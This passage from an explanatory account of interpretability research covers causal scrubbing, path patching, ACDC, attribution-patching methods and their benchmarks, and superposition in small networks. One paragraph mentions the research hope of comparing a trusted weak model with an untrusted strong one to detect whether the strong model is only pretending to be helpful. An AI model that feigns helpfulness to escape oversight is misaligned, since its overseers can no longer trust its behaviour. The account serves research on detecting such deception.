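- **Key**, which determines what it can find at an earlier position, comes only from the token before that position, by way of the previous token head.
- **Value**, which determines what it copies, comes only from the token at the position it attends to.

The team tested these claims on ordinary web text, looking only at predictions that followed tokens for which induction tends to help. The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads ran on an unrelated text. The scores for this application are shares of that 0.053 difference, so they can't be compared directly with the parenthesis scores.

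Together, the three claims recovered only 35%. The team then revised the hypothesis several times.

| Hypothesis | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, with attention patterns taken from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
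| Queries and keys use four first-layer heads without any swaps | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| For queries, three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| The previous token head also has some exceptions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first revision accounted for the many first-layer heads that attend partly to the current token. They transform its representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads probably learn to use the result. The second revision allowed for longer matches. In the Dursley example, "D" followed by "urs" has appeared before, which is stronger evidence for "ley" than a match on "urs" alone.

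The next revision recovered 91% but explained less, because it left the previous token head and three others as they were and made no claim about what they do. The team then noticed that those three heads often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. All the copies have the same representation at that stage, so attending to any of them produces the same output. The team could therefore replace the three heads' varied attention patterns with the simple rule that each head attends to the current token, and still recover 86%.

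The last row came from looking at when the previous token head doesn't attend to the previous token. After "I've", for example, it skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". After "a", it often attends two tokens back. Sorting positions into typical and atypical ones raised the score to 89%.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the main post of the published version, reports the 86% result and argues that reaching such a precise hypothesis would have been much harder with improvised tests. This is the strongest evidence for the method from either application, because the low first score led to several specific discoveries about the model. That score didn't surprise the researchers who wrote the original induction paper, however. When Redwood asked some of them to guess it, their guesses were fairly close to 35%. Most of these hypotheses specify which paths carry information but not what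 that information is, so even 89% was some way from a full explanation. Redwood researchers later refined the result with path patching.

### How a wrong explanation can pass

A low score shows that a hypothesis is wrong or incomplete, but a high score doesn't show that it is right. The simplest example is the hypothesis that every detail of every part of the network matters. It allows no swaps that could change anything, so it recovers 100% of the loss but explains nothing. A score is useful only alongside a judgment of how specific the hypothesis is, and Redwood had no formal measure of specificity.

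Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on artificial graphs whose correct explanation they knew. The method reliably recognized true hypotheses and could measure how wrong a false one was, but they also found limitations.

One problem is that the score compares averages, so errors on different inputs can cancel. Suppose the numbers in the toy example are dice rolls, and node A really checks whether the first number is greater than 4. The network is then wrong whenever the first number is 4 and the second is 3 or less, which happens 1 time in 12. If a researcher scrubs the network assuming that A checks for numbers greater than 3, some mistakes move to other rolls. On a roll of 6 and 1, for instance, A might receive an activation from a roll of 4, and the network would wrongly answer false. The overall error rate is still 1 in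 12, so the wrong hypothesis gets a perfect score.

Comparing the outputs for each input separately would expose this error. Chan and colleagues considered comparing more than the average but decided against it, because the researcher would then also have to explain random noise in the model's outputs.

Errors can also cancel within a single prediction. In one of the team's examples, an induction head adds 10 to the right answer's logit, another head subtracts 3, and the rest of the network adds 3. A researcher who finds only the first head can account for the total of 10. The team expected exact cancellation to be rare, and thought purely harmful components were unlikely when the test uses the same data as training. But the negative name movers show that such components exist on narrow tasks.

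In the most extreme example, the hypothesis supplies knowledge that the model lacks. The model must guess the value of a bit that it cannot compute. In easy rounds, it gets 2 points for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. In hard rounds, it gets 10 or loses 20. It can also say "I don't know" for no points. The best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and decline in hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points per round if the two kinds of round are equally common.

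Suppose a researcher claims that the model outputs the correct answer in hard rounds. For each hard round, causal scrubbing draws on other rounds that would have the same output if this hypothesis were true. Half of those are hard rounds, where the model says "I don't know". The other half are easy rounds in which the model's guess equals the answer needed. The scrubbed model therefore gives the right answer in half of the hard rounds and is never wrong in them, for an average of 5 points. Its average in easy rounds falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but its overall average rises about tenfold, from 0.25 to about 2.6, even though the hypothesis is completely false.

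Scores also depend on how the researcher writes the graph. In the parenthesis experiments, the team split head 2.1's input at each position into four terms and ran each on a different string. This made the hypothesis more specific, which normally lowers the score, but the score rose from 77% to 84%. Mixing the terms had diluted the misleading signals that made head 2.1 reject balanced strings. The team concluded that the improvement wasn't legitimate, because the more specific hypothesis also allowed all four terms to come from the same string, which gave 77% again.

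Researchers can rewrite the graph with no obvious limit. A researcher could replace the whole network with a table of its outputs, which gives the same answers but doesn't describe how the network works. Causal scrubbing has no rule against this, so it relies on researchers to choose sensible graphs.

Finally, a score applies only to the data in the test. The parenthesis model had also trained on strings designed to fool other models, but the team left them out of its experiments because the model did worse on them and its behavior there would have been much harder to explain. For induction heads, the choice of data determines whether the behavior includes only exact repeats or also cases where a similar token appeared earlier.

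### Arguments that later arguments can overturn

The team didn't expect to fix these problems by adjusting the algorithm, because it didn't think researchers could prove an explanation. This view came largely from Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), which was developing what it called heuristic explanations of model behavior.

A heuristic explanation is an argument that is reasonable given what it includes but, unlike a mathematical proof, can later be overturned by something it left out. For example, if two events each happen half the time, a reasonable first estimate is that they happen together a quarter of the time. Learning that one usually accompanies the other raises the estimate. Causal scrubbing similarly treats parts of the network as unrelated unless the hypothesis includes the relationship between them. In each of the examples where a false hypothesis passes, the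 hypothesis leaves out a relationship that would have lowered the score.

Chan and colleagues therefore proposed adding an opponent, an idea they credited mostly to ARC. After one side proposes a hypothesis, the opponent tries to change its score as much as possible by adding details that rule out some of the swaps. The hypothesis would pass only if no such addition changed its score much. In the game with easy and hard rounds, the opponent could require that hard rounds be swapped only with other hard rounds, and the false gain would disappear. In the parenthesis experiment, it could require all four terms to come from the same string.

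This solves the team's own examples but requires combining the two sides' hypotheses, which may be impossible if the sides have rewritten the network as graphs of different shapes. ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for some time without solving it. The team also had no good way to reward specific explanations or ensure that people could understand the ones that survived.

Redwood was interested in uses for explanations that didn't require anyone to understand them. ARC hoped to search for similar explanations automatically and use them while training a model, as part of its work on getting models to report what they internally represent as true. Redwood also suggested comparing a weak model that developers trust with a strong one that they don't. If the two take similar actions, the structure of the explanation might show whether the strong model is only pretending to be helpful.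 These were hopes for a future method, since neither of Redwood's applications of causal scrubbing involved such uses.

### The earlier work at Stanford

A group at Stanford led by Atticus Geiger had been testing explanations by swapping activations since 2020. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, the group's first study examined how transformers handle negation and relationships between word meanings. Papers in 2021 and 2022 developed the theory and applied it to other language tasks and to images. Chan and colleagues compared causal scrubbing with ordinary ablation and with a patching method called causal tracing, but their discussion of related work didn't mention the Stanford papers.

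The Stanford method uses interchange interventions, in which a researcher makes the same swap in the network and in the interpretation and checks that their outputs still agree. In the toy example, the input (5, 0, 7) gives the answer "true" because the first number is greater than 3. Suppose the researcher replaces A's activation with the one from (1, 2, 4). In the interpretation, A's check now fails and B's was already failing, so the answer becomes "false". If the hypothesis is right, the network's answer should also change to "false". Causal scrubbing would never make this swap while keeping the rest of the input, because it only makes swaps that should leave every value in the interpretation unchanged.

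Interchange interventions test whether a researcher can change the network's answer in a predictable way, while causal scrubbing tests whether the answer survives changes that shouldn't matter. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) found that neither test is always stricter than the other. Interchange interventions can reject a hypothesis that everything matters, which causal scrubbing always accepts. They also compare outputs one input at a time, so errors can't cancel across examples. But causal scrubbing splits the network into a tree, which lets it combine more inputs in a single run and can expose errors that interchange interventions miss. Both methods check only the final output, so they can accept an interpretation that contains imaginary mechanisms, as long as those mechanisms never affect the answer.

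Jenner and colleagues suspected that many of the differences were historical accidents. For example, a researcher could easily combine Redwood's tree with the Stanford group's comparison of individual outputs. Jenner's team was also unsure that a stricter test is always better, because it makes an acceptable explanation harder to find and nobody had established how much the extra strictness helps on new inputs.

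Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, placed both methods within a single theory. Under this theory, a simple model describes a complicated one faithfully if changing a part of the simple model has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the complicated one. *Causal Abstraction* treats causal scrubbing and circuit analysis as forms of ablation, and path patching as a series of interchange interventions in which some activations come from earlier interventions. It also covers sparse autoencoders and several other methods. The theory gives researchers common terms for comparing Redwood's method with others, but it doesn't by itself determine which test they should use or how high a score should be.

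### How much researchers use it now

Few researchers outside Redwood took up the full procedure. One small sign of this is *Causal Scrubbing* (Wache, 2023), a topic page on the forum where Redwood published the method. By May 2024, it listed six posts, four of them Redwood's own. A reader commenting on the main post pointed to several other uses, mostly on toy models. For instance, two researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a pair of interpretability puzzles.

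The method takes a lot of work because researchers have to turn an informal idea into a pair of graphs and decide which activations to swap together. Redwood ran its experiments on its own software, which the team warned would take outsiders a long time to understand. Causal scrubbing can also require a great deal of computation, because the number of paths in the tree can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

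The scores were also hard to interpret. A few months after publication, one co-author wrote that their biggest regret was having thought they knew what the numbers meant. Shlegeris later said he lost interest because he had come to believe that interpretability wouldn't produce very faithful explanations of anything larger than a toy model, so measuring faithfulness precisely no longer seemed important. The low scores contributed to Redwood's wider loss of confidence in interpretability.

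Researchers still use resampling ablation, one part of the method, more than they use causal scrubbing as a whole. The automated circuit searches that followed in 2023 addressed the earlier step of finding a hypothesis to test.

Some newer work judges explanations by whether they help predict behavior, which Chan and colleagues recommended alongside causal scrubbing. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to find unexpected behavior in language models and explain it by editing the prompts, then asked other agents to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only read the conversation. This test doesn't require a graph of the network, and it can compare an explanation based on a model's internals with one based only on its words.

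## Path patching and the automatic search for circuits

Causal scrubbing requires researchers to state what each part of a network computes. Redwood also developed a simpler test for the smaller claim that only certain paths through a network matter for a behavior. A path is one route from input to output, for example from a particular word through head 0.0, then head 1.5, to the prediction. Wang and colleagues had introduced path patching to measure the effect of chosen heads while they searched for the name circuit. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any collection of paths and scored the collection as a whole.

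Researchers then began to automate the search. The program ACDC tests a model's connections one by one, while later methods estimate the importance of every connection at once. These newer methods are far faster and do well on recent benchmarks, but how they rank depends on how researchers score a circuit. Repeated searches can also find different circuits for the same behavior.

### Scoring a set of paths

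In path patching, researchers list the paths they think matter, then run the network on two texts. The listed paths get the reference text, and all the others get a second, counterfactual text. If the list is right, the output should be the same as for the reference text alone. As in causal scrubbing, this requires splitting the network into a tree. Path patching is a special case of causal scrubbing, and it takes less computation because each test needs only two texts.

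Let *G*(*r*) be the network's output on the reference text and *G*(*c*) its output on the counterfactual. *G*ₕ(*r*, *c*) is the output when only the listed paths get the reference text, and δ is some measure of the difference between two outputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define:

- **Average unexplained effect (AUE)**, the average of δ(*G*(*r*), *G*ₕ(*r*, *c*)). This is the error that remains when only the listed paths carry the right information.
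- **Average total effect (ATE)**, the average of δ(*G*(*r*), *G*(*c*)). This is the error when no path carries it.
- **Proportion explained**, (1 − AUE / ATE) × 100%.

Suppose a network has two layers, each of which adds its result to a running sum that starts as the input *x*. The first layer doubles *x*, so the sum becomes 3*x*. The second layer copies that sum, which brings the output to 6*x*. Of this, *x* comes straight from the input, 2*x* through the first layer only, *x* through the second only, and 2*x* through both. A researcher claims that the path through both layers doesn't matter, and tests this on two pairs of inputs.

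| Reference | Counterfactual | Output on the reference | Output on the counterfactual | Output in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 24 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 24 | 6 | 18 |

The test output is off by 6 both times, so the AUE is 6. The ATE is 18, and the proportion explained is 1 − 6/18, or 67%.

The average output is 15 with or without the swap, because the two errors cancel. Causal scrubbing and the name circuit's faithfulness score compare only averages, so they would give this false claim a perfect score. The AUE avoids the problem by measuring each error before averaging. But if the measure is the loss of a very confident model, a poor explanation can still score very high, as one did in the parenthesis experiment.

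### What the textbook account of induction leaves out

The team applied the test to induction heads in a two-layer model with no MLPs. Redwood had already tested the standard account of these heads with causal scrubbing, but only on predictions where induction tends to help. This time the team measured the change in loss on every prediction in the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts.

The textbook account explained 28.2%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then added paths in three stages:

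1. **The current word by way of the first layer (48.6%).** Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend partly to their own position raised the score for the induction heads' values from 64% to 86% and for their queries from 49% to 73%. The score for their keys rose by only about 2 points, which suggested that the keys used something else.
2. **Longer matches (55.2%).** Head 0.6 attends to several recent words, and a window of three was the shortest that worked well.
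3. **Repetition without a match (73.5%).** To find what was still missing, the team marked the individual words on which the patched model did better or worse than the original.

One of the marked passages mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the original model wrongly predicted "Folk", as induction would. The patched model was less capable of induction and did better on "Jazz", but it did worse on words that had appeared before, such as the "Bat" in the surname Batiste. The team proposed that head 1.5 also does what they called parroting, which makes words that have already appeared more likely to appear again, whatever comes before them. Parroting requires information about which word is at each earlier position, and adding the paths that carry this information accounted for the last 18.3 points.

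The first two additions repeat what causal scrubbing had found. Parroting was new, and the wider choice of text probably helped reveal it. More than a quarter of the effect was still unexplained, even though the model was far simpler than GPT-2 small.

### Eight heads that are enough

The team's second study used GPT-2 small and prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-". The model usually completes the range with a somewhat larger number, and it favors round ones. To find which heads use the first number, the team substituted a different number along all paths through one head at a time. It measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

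Adding random noise to the input pointed to more heads than substituting another number did. With noise on the paths through head 5.6, the chance that the model completed the range with any number fell from 88.1% to 82.5%, while substitution lowered it only to 88.0%. This head probably helps the model recognize that a number came before the hyphen. Since every substitute was also a number, path patching missed this head and found only heads that respond to *which* number it was.

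The team then built a list of heads, starting with the one that had the largest effect. Two heads, 9.1 and 8.8, recovered 72.8% of the original performance, and eight of the model's 144 heads recovered 98.0%.

This result shows that the eight heads are sufficient on these prompts, but the other 136 could still be doing some of the same work. The paper explains the difference with a majority vote. Suppose nine identical heads each read the number and vote on the answer. If five get the right text and four get the wrong one, the five win, so a list of any five heads scores 100%. But if someone disabled those five, the remaining four would still vote for the right answer. The completeness test for the name circuit was meant to detect this kind of redundancy, but the proportion explained includes no such check. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also had no evidence yet that a better score makes an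 explanation more useful, for instance for finding inputs that fool a model.

The underlying idea is older than Redwood. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect, had defined path-specific effects, and the team points out that its measurement is a version of them. Jesse Vig and colleagues had applied this kind of analysis, called causal mediation, to language models in 2020. In one of their examples, changing "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" changes the model's next word from "she" to "he". They changed the activation of one neuron or head and measured how much of the switch this caused. Redwood's test instead changes everything except the parts that supposedly matter and checks that the output stays the same.

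### ACDC: cutting connections one by one

Redwood's researchers had chosen the induction paths by looking at attention patterns and using what they already knew about such heads. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted a program to do this part of the work. Four of the five authors did some of the research at Redwood, including Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the name circuit. They called the program ACDC, for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It works as follows:

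1. The researcher chooses prompts that show the behavior, matching prompts that don't, and a threshold τ. For the name task, the matching prompts were the sentences with three different names.
2. The program starts with every connection in place and goes through the model's components from the output back toward the input.
3. At each component, it cuts one incoming connection by replacing what the connection carries with the value from the matching prompt. It then measures the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the cut-down network.
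4. If the cut raises the divergence by less than τ, the connection stays out for good. Otherwise the program restores it.
5. After the program has tried every connection, the ones that remain are the circuit.

In one run on the name task, the threshold τ was 0.0575. If the divergence was 0.20 and removing a connection raised it to 0.23, the program would drop that connection, but it would keep one whose removal raised the divergence to 0.30. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. Because each removal is permanent, the program tests later connections in a network that is already missing others, and in one experiment the order of testing affected the result.

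Conmy and colleagues evaluated ACDC by checking whether it recovered the connections in circuits that people had found by hand. They compared it with subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the model's components, and head importance scoring, which ranks components by a gradient. Each score below is the area under a curve that plots correct connections found against incorrect ones included, as the threshold varies. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

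| Behavior | ACDC | ACDC using the task's own measure | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the right name | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Comparing years | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Completing Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.805 |

ACDC scored highest on all three tasks when it used the KL divergence. When it used each task's original measure, such as the logit difference, its score on comparing years fell below chance.

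The paper's main result comes from the year task, in which GPT-2 small reads "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of them in the circuit that people had found by hand. The team's version of that circuit has 262 connections, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of it.

On the name task, ACDC took eight minutes to find a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. It missed the negative name movers, which work against the right answer. When ACDC scores circuits by logit difference, removing these heads improves the score, so it never keeps them. KL divergence counts any departure from the model's predictions as an error, but with it ACDC found the negative heads only at a very low threshold, where it also included heads that aren't in the published circuit.

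ACDC was scored against circuits that people had found by hand, so some of its apparent mistakes may have been parts that people overlooked. On the documentation task, it included a head that the original researchers hadn't listed at first but later added to improve their circuit. A larger ACDC circuit with 258 connections also matched the model's predictions better than the researchers' set of heads, which had 464 (a divergence of 0.33 compared with 0.83).

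ACDC automates only the search for connections. A researcher still has to choose the behavior and the prompts beforehand, and work out afterward what each head does.

### Estimating every effect from one gradient

ACDC runs the model again for every connection it tests. On GPT-2 small, some of the larger searches took several hours. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed for language models, estimates all the effects together. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's score changes as each activation changes slightly:

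estimated effect = (activation on the changed prompt − activation on the original) · gradient

A single backward pass computes the gradient for every activation. These gradients and one ordinary run on each prompt are enough to estimate the effect of patching any connection in the model.

Attribution patching's estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate between the old activation and the new one. This assumption fails badly in the invented network from the start of this account. Its head writes 4 for questions and 8 for statements, and its logit difference is the distance from that number to 6. At 4, the logit difference falls by 1 for each unit the head's output rises, so attribution patching predicts that changing 4 to 8 will lower the logit difference by 4. The logit difference actually falls by 2 as the output goes from 4 to 6, then rises by 2 as it goes from 6 to 8, so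 the true effect is zero.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, ranked all of a model's connections this way and kept those with the largest estimated effects. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of the three tasks in the table above. Its individual estimates were poor, however. On the documentation task, they accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were typically about twice as large as the true effects. EAP could still do well because it only has to rank important connections above unimportant ones. Running ACDC on the connections EAP kept gave better results than EAP alone, so Syed and colleagues recommended using EAP first and then ACDC.

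EAP can't use KL divergence, the metric that worked best for ACDC. A model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the slope there is also zero and every estimate would be zero.

In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for important components that the estimates miss. Their main concern was scale. On a 1,024-token prompt, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations, and ordinary patching would need a separate run for each. They proposed using the estimates to choose a short list and then patching only the components on it. This catches components whose estimates are too high, but it misses those whose estimates are wrongly near zero, because they never make the list.

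The team found two common causes of such misses. One is attention concentrated almost entirely on a single word. A slight change in the head's query then has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, even if a very different query would move the attention elsewhere. The remedy is to recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after them, which takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

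The other cause is cancellation. If a component raises the score by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through later layers, its true effect is 1, but overestimating the second part as 5 makes the total zero. The team therefore blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates, since blocking the right layer prevents the cancellation. This takes one backward pass per layer.

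Kramár and colleagues called the version with both corrections AtP\*. On models with up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than any alternative they tried, and AtP\* did better still. The correction for cancellation helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because a cancellation on one prompt often doesn't occur on another, so they recommended the full version mainly for studying a single pair of prompts.

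Another refinement, EAP-IG, measures the gradient at several points between the two prompts and averages the results. In the invented network, the slope is −1 between 4 and 6 and +1 between 6 and 8, so the average is 0, which gives the correct answer. With five points, the faster form of EAP-IG needs about five times as much computation as EAP. The slower form repeats the process for every layer.

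Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the remaining error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not to the patched component itself. Corrections based only on the component's own curve therefore don't work, and one they tried was worse than no correction. They instead calculated how the gradient changes in the direction of the patch, which takes one more backward pass. Repeating this in five small steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers can limit the correction to components whose estimates look unreliable.

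### Which method does best in 2025 and 2026

Circuits found by hand are a doubtful standard, and almost none exist for larger models. For the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues instead measured how well circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of a model's connections reproduce its preference for the right answer. The table gives the average distance between circuit and model across those sizes, so 0 is best. The Qwen-2.5 model in the table has half a billion parameters.

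| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Names, Llama-3.1-8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, cheaper form | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, layer by layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

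The form of EAP-IG that needs less compute did best on average across the benchmark. It had no advantage over plain EAP on the hard science questions, and all the methods did worse on those questions than on the names task.

The result for Qwen-2.5 shows that measuring every effect exactly didn't guarantee a good circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is slow. They also point out that the effect of cutting one connection in an intact model may not predict the effect of cutting many. ACDC partly accounts for this by testing each connection with its earlier cuts in place, but the comparison didn't include ACDC or AtP\*.

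*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes some further gains from a public competition on the same benchmark. One team averaged the rankings from several methods. Another repeated EAP-IG on different samples of prompts and dropped connections that helped in some samples and hurt in others. This second method matched the model more closely than the form of EAP-IG that needs less compute in three of nine tests, tied in three and did worse in three. Its worst result was on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1-8B, where it scored 0.45 and EAP-IG scored 0.14 (lower is better).

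The benchmark's other score rewards task performance alone. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the averaging team raised this score from 1.85 to 2.43, but its circuits were no closer to the model than those of EAP-IG. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) attributes most of a newer method's lead on this score to the same kind of overshoot. Such a circuit may be useful to someone who wants the parts that help with a task, but it describes the model's behavior poorly because it leaves out components like the negative name movers.

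ACDC is still used, although it is slow. The software library *CircuitKIT* (2026) includes it among its established methods so that users can compare the circuits different methods find. *IBCircuit* (2026) reports that a newer method recovered the name circuit better than ACDC did, but the year circuit less well. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares ACDC with two gradient methods on models with 7 and 12 billion parameters, using only ten pairs of prompts because ACDC takes so long to run. The gradient methods' circuits shared far more connections with each other than with ACDC's circuits, but their overlap with ACDC's was still at least six times what chance would produce.

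Low overlap needn't mean that one of the circuits is wrong. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC 75 times on a simple copying task, across five models and with both common and rare words. The circuits contained different connections, even when the researchers repeated a search with the same kind of words. But a circuit found with rare words generally worked on common ones too, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of the performance. The researchers also trained small models to use two different mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference.

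The same study found that a method researchers often use to test circuits can overstate accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The method keeps every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, not just the connections that the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues advise testing only the selected connections, and running the search several times and keeping the connections that most runs select.

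## Two harder questions: neurons with several meanings, and "is" versus "was"

The circuits Redwood mapped were mostly made of attention heads, and most of the behaviors it studied looked easy to explain. In 2022 its researchers also worked on two problems that this approach avoided. One was polysemanticity, in which a single neuron responds to several unrelated features of the input, making MLPs hard to interpret. The other was how a model makes a common but messy choice, such as between "is" and "was" as the next word.

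### Why a neuron can have several meanings

A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French. A network would be easier to read if each neuron responded to only one feature. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways a neuron can end up responding to several. Two neurons can be drawn as the axes of a graph, with each feature as an arrow showing how strongly it activates each neuron. If two arrows are at right angles to each other but tilted relative to the axes, both neurons respond to both features, though a researcher could undo the mixing by rotating the axes. The harder case is a network with more features than neurons. Three arrows on a flat page can't all be at right angles to each other, so some overlap whichever axes the researcher picks. Researchers call this superposition, and the Redwood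 team studied this second case.

The team measured how much room each feature gets with a quantity called capacity. If *W*ᵢ is the arrow for feature *i*, its capacity is

*C*ᵢ = (*W*ᵢ · *W*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

The dot product of two arrows is zero when they are at right angles. The numerator depends only on the length of the feature's own arrow, while the denominator also counts its overlap with every other feature. A feature that overlaps with no others has a capacity of 1, meaning it has a whole dimension to itself, and a feature that the network ignores has a capacity of 0. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of neurons.

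Suppose two features share one neuron, and both arrows have length 1. Each then has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 1) = ½. If the second arrow is half as long, the capacities are 0.8 and 0.2, which still add to 1.

### When sharing a neuron pays

In Redwood's toy task, the network receives one number for each feature and must output a weighted sum of their squares. The weight is the feature's importance. Each neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a constant, and squares the total. With one neuron per feature, the network can do this perfectly. If a single neuron handles two equally important features, it computes

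(*wx*₁ + *wx*₂)² = *w*²*x*₁² + *w*²*x*₂² + 2*w*²*x*₁*x*₂

The task is to compute the first two terms. The third is interference, an error that occurs only when both features are present. The network could avoid it by using the neuron for only one feature, but then it would not represent the other at all.

Which option is better depends on how often the features are present. Scherlis and colleagues express this through the kurtosis *k*, which is high for a number that is usually zero and occasionally large. For two features of importance 1, their formula gives an average loss of *k* − 1 if one feature gets the neuron, and 4(*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1) if the features share it in the best possible way. Sharing gives the lower loss whenever *k* is above 3. The table assumes that each feature, when present, is equally likely to take any value in a range centered on zero.

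| How often each feature is present | *k* | Loss if one feature gets the neuron | Loss if they share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.8 | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| 60% of the time | 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 20% of the time | 9 | 8.00 | 3.20 |

(Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the formula assumes that rarer features take larger values.) Two independent features that are each present 20% of the time occur together only 4% of the time, so the interference does little harm.

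With more features and neurons, the best solution allocates capacity to the features where it reduces the loss most. If several features each have only part of a dimension, a little extra capacity must reduce the loss equally for each of them, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity still reduces the loss by more than this amount as the feature nears a full dimension, and it gets none if even the first bit of capacity would reduce the loss by less.

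When *k* is 9, for example, each feature whose importance is above a certain cutoff gets its own dimension. The cutoff depends on the number of neurons, and the network ignores features below a quarter of it. Features in between share dimensions, and one at half the cutoff gets a third of a dimension. If all features are equally important, each gets a share of a dimension equal to the number of neurons divided by the number of features. But if *k* is below 3, features don't share dimensions, and the network represents only as many features as it has neurons. When the team trained small networks with six features and three neurons, the results fit this account. Two more common kinds of neuron gave the same general pattern.

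### How this fits with Anthropic's work

The Redwood team built on a toy model of superposition that Anthropic had published shortly before. Anthropic's network compresses a list of numbers into a shorter list and then recovers the original, while Redwood's does a calculation that seems to need more neurons than the network has. In both, as a feature becomes more important, it goes from being ignored to sharing a dimension with other features to having its own. Anthropic had noticed that many features have a capacity of exactly 0 or 1, and Redwood's account of how capacity is divided explains why.

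The two networks differ in how their features share dimensions. In Anthropic's, many features have a capacity close to ½, presumably because they form pairs that point in opposite directions along one dimension. A researcher who found the right axes would then see a neuron with just two meanings. In Redwood's network, all the features that share dimensions overlap in one large group, so the neurons mix many features whichever axes the researcher uses. Scherlis and colleagues suggested that a network's design might affect the size of these groups, which would give developers some control over how easy it is to interpret. However, they had defined their features themselves and made them independent of one another, whereas in a language model most of the problem is finding the features.

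People also disagree about whether superposition is the right description of language models. The question came up in the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written debate in which Greenblatt and Shlegeris were the skeptics and Neel Nanda was more hopeful. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, imagined a network that draws animals using fifty numbers, such as furriness and tail length. A sparse autoencoder trained on it might find a "giraffe" feature, but the part that does the drawing would use only the fifty numbers. A pseudonymous commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that a language model can do a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time, and has too little room to keep separate numbers for each, so it plausibly reuses the same ones. Neither argument shows how much superposition there is in a given model.

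### How a small model chooses between "is" and "was"

Redwood never published its study of "is" and "was". The evidence is a short passage that Shlegeris wrote in a recruiting post in late 2022, and what he and Greenblatt recalled on their podcast years later. They have released no data, so outsiders can't check how many effects Greenblatt found or how much of the models' behavior these explained.

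Greenblatt studied language models with two to four layers. By his and Shlegeris's account, he wanted a behavior that mattered to the model's performance, whether or not it looked easy to explain. The choice between "is" and "was" accounts for a relatively large part of a small model's loss.

He rewrote each model's prediction as a sum of terms of different orders. A first-order term is what one word contributes by itself. Suppose "last" raises the score of "was" over "is" by 0.2 and "year" raises it by 0.1, but the two together raise it by 1.5. The remaining 1.2 is the second-order term for the pair. A third-order term is what three words add beyond their first- and second-order terms.

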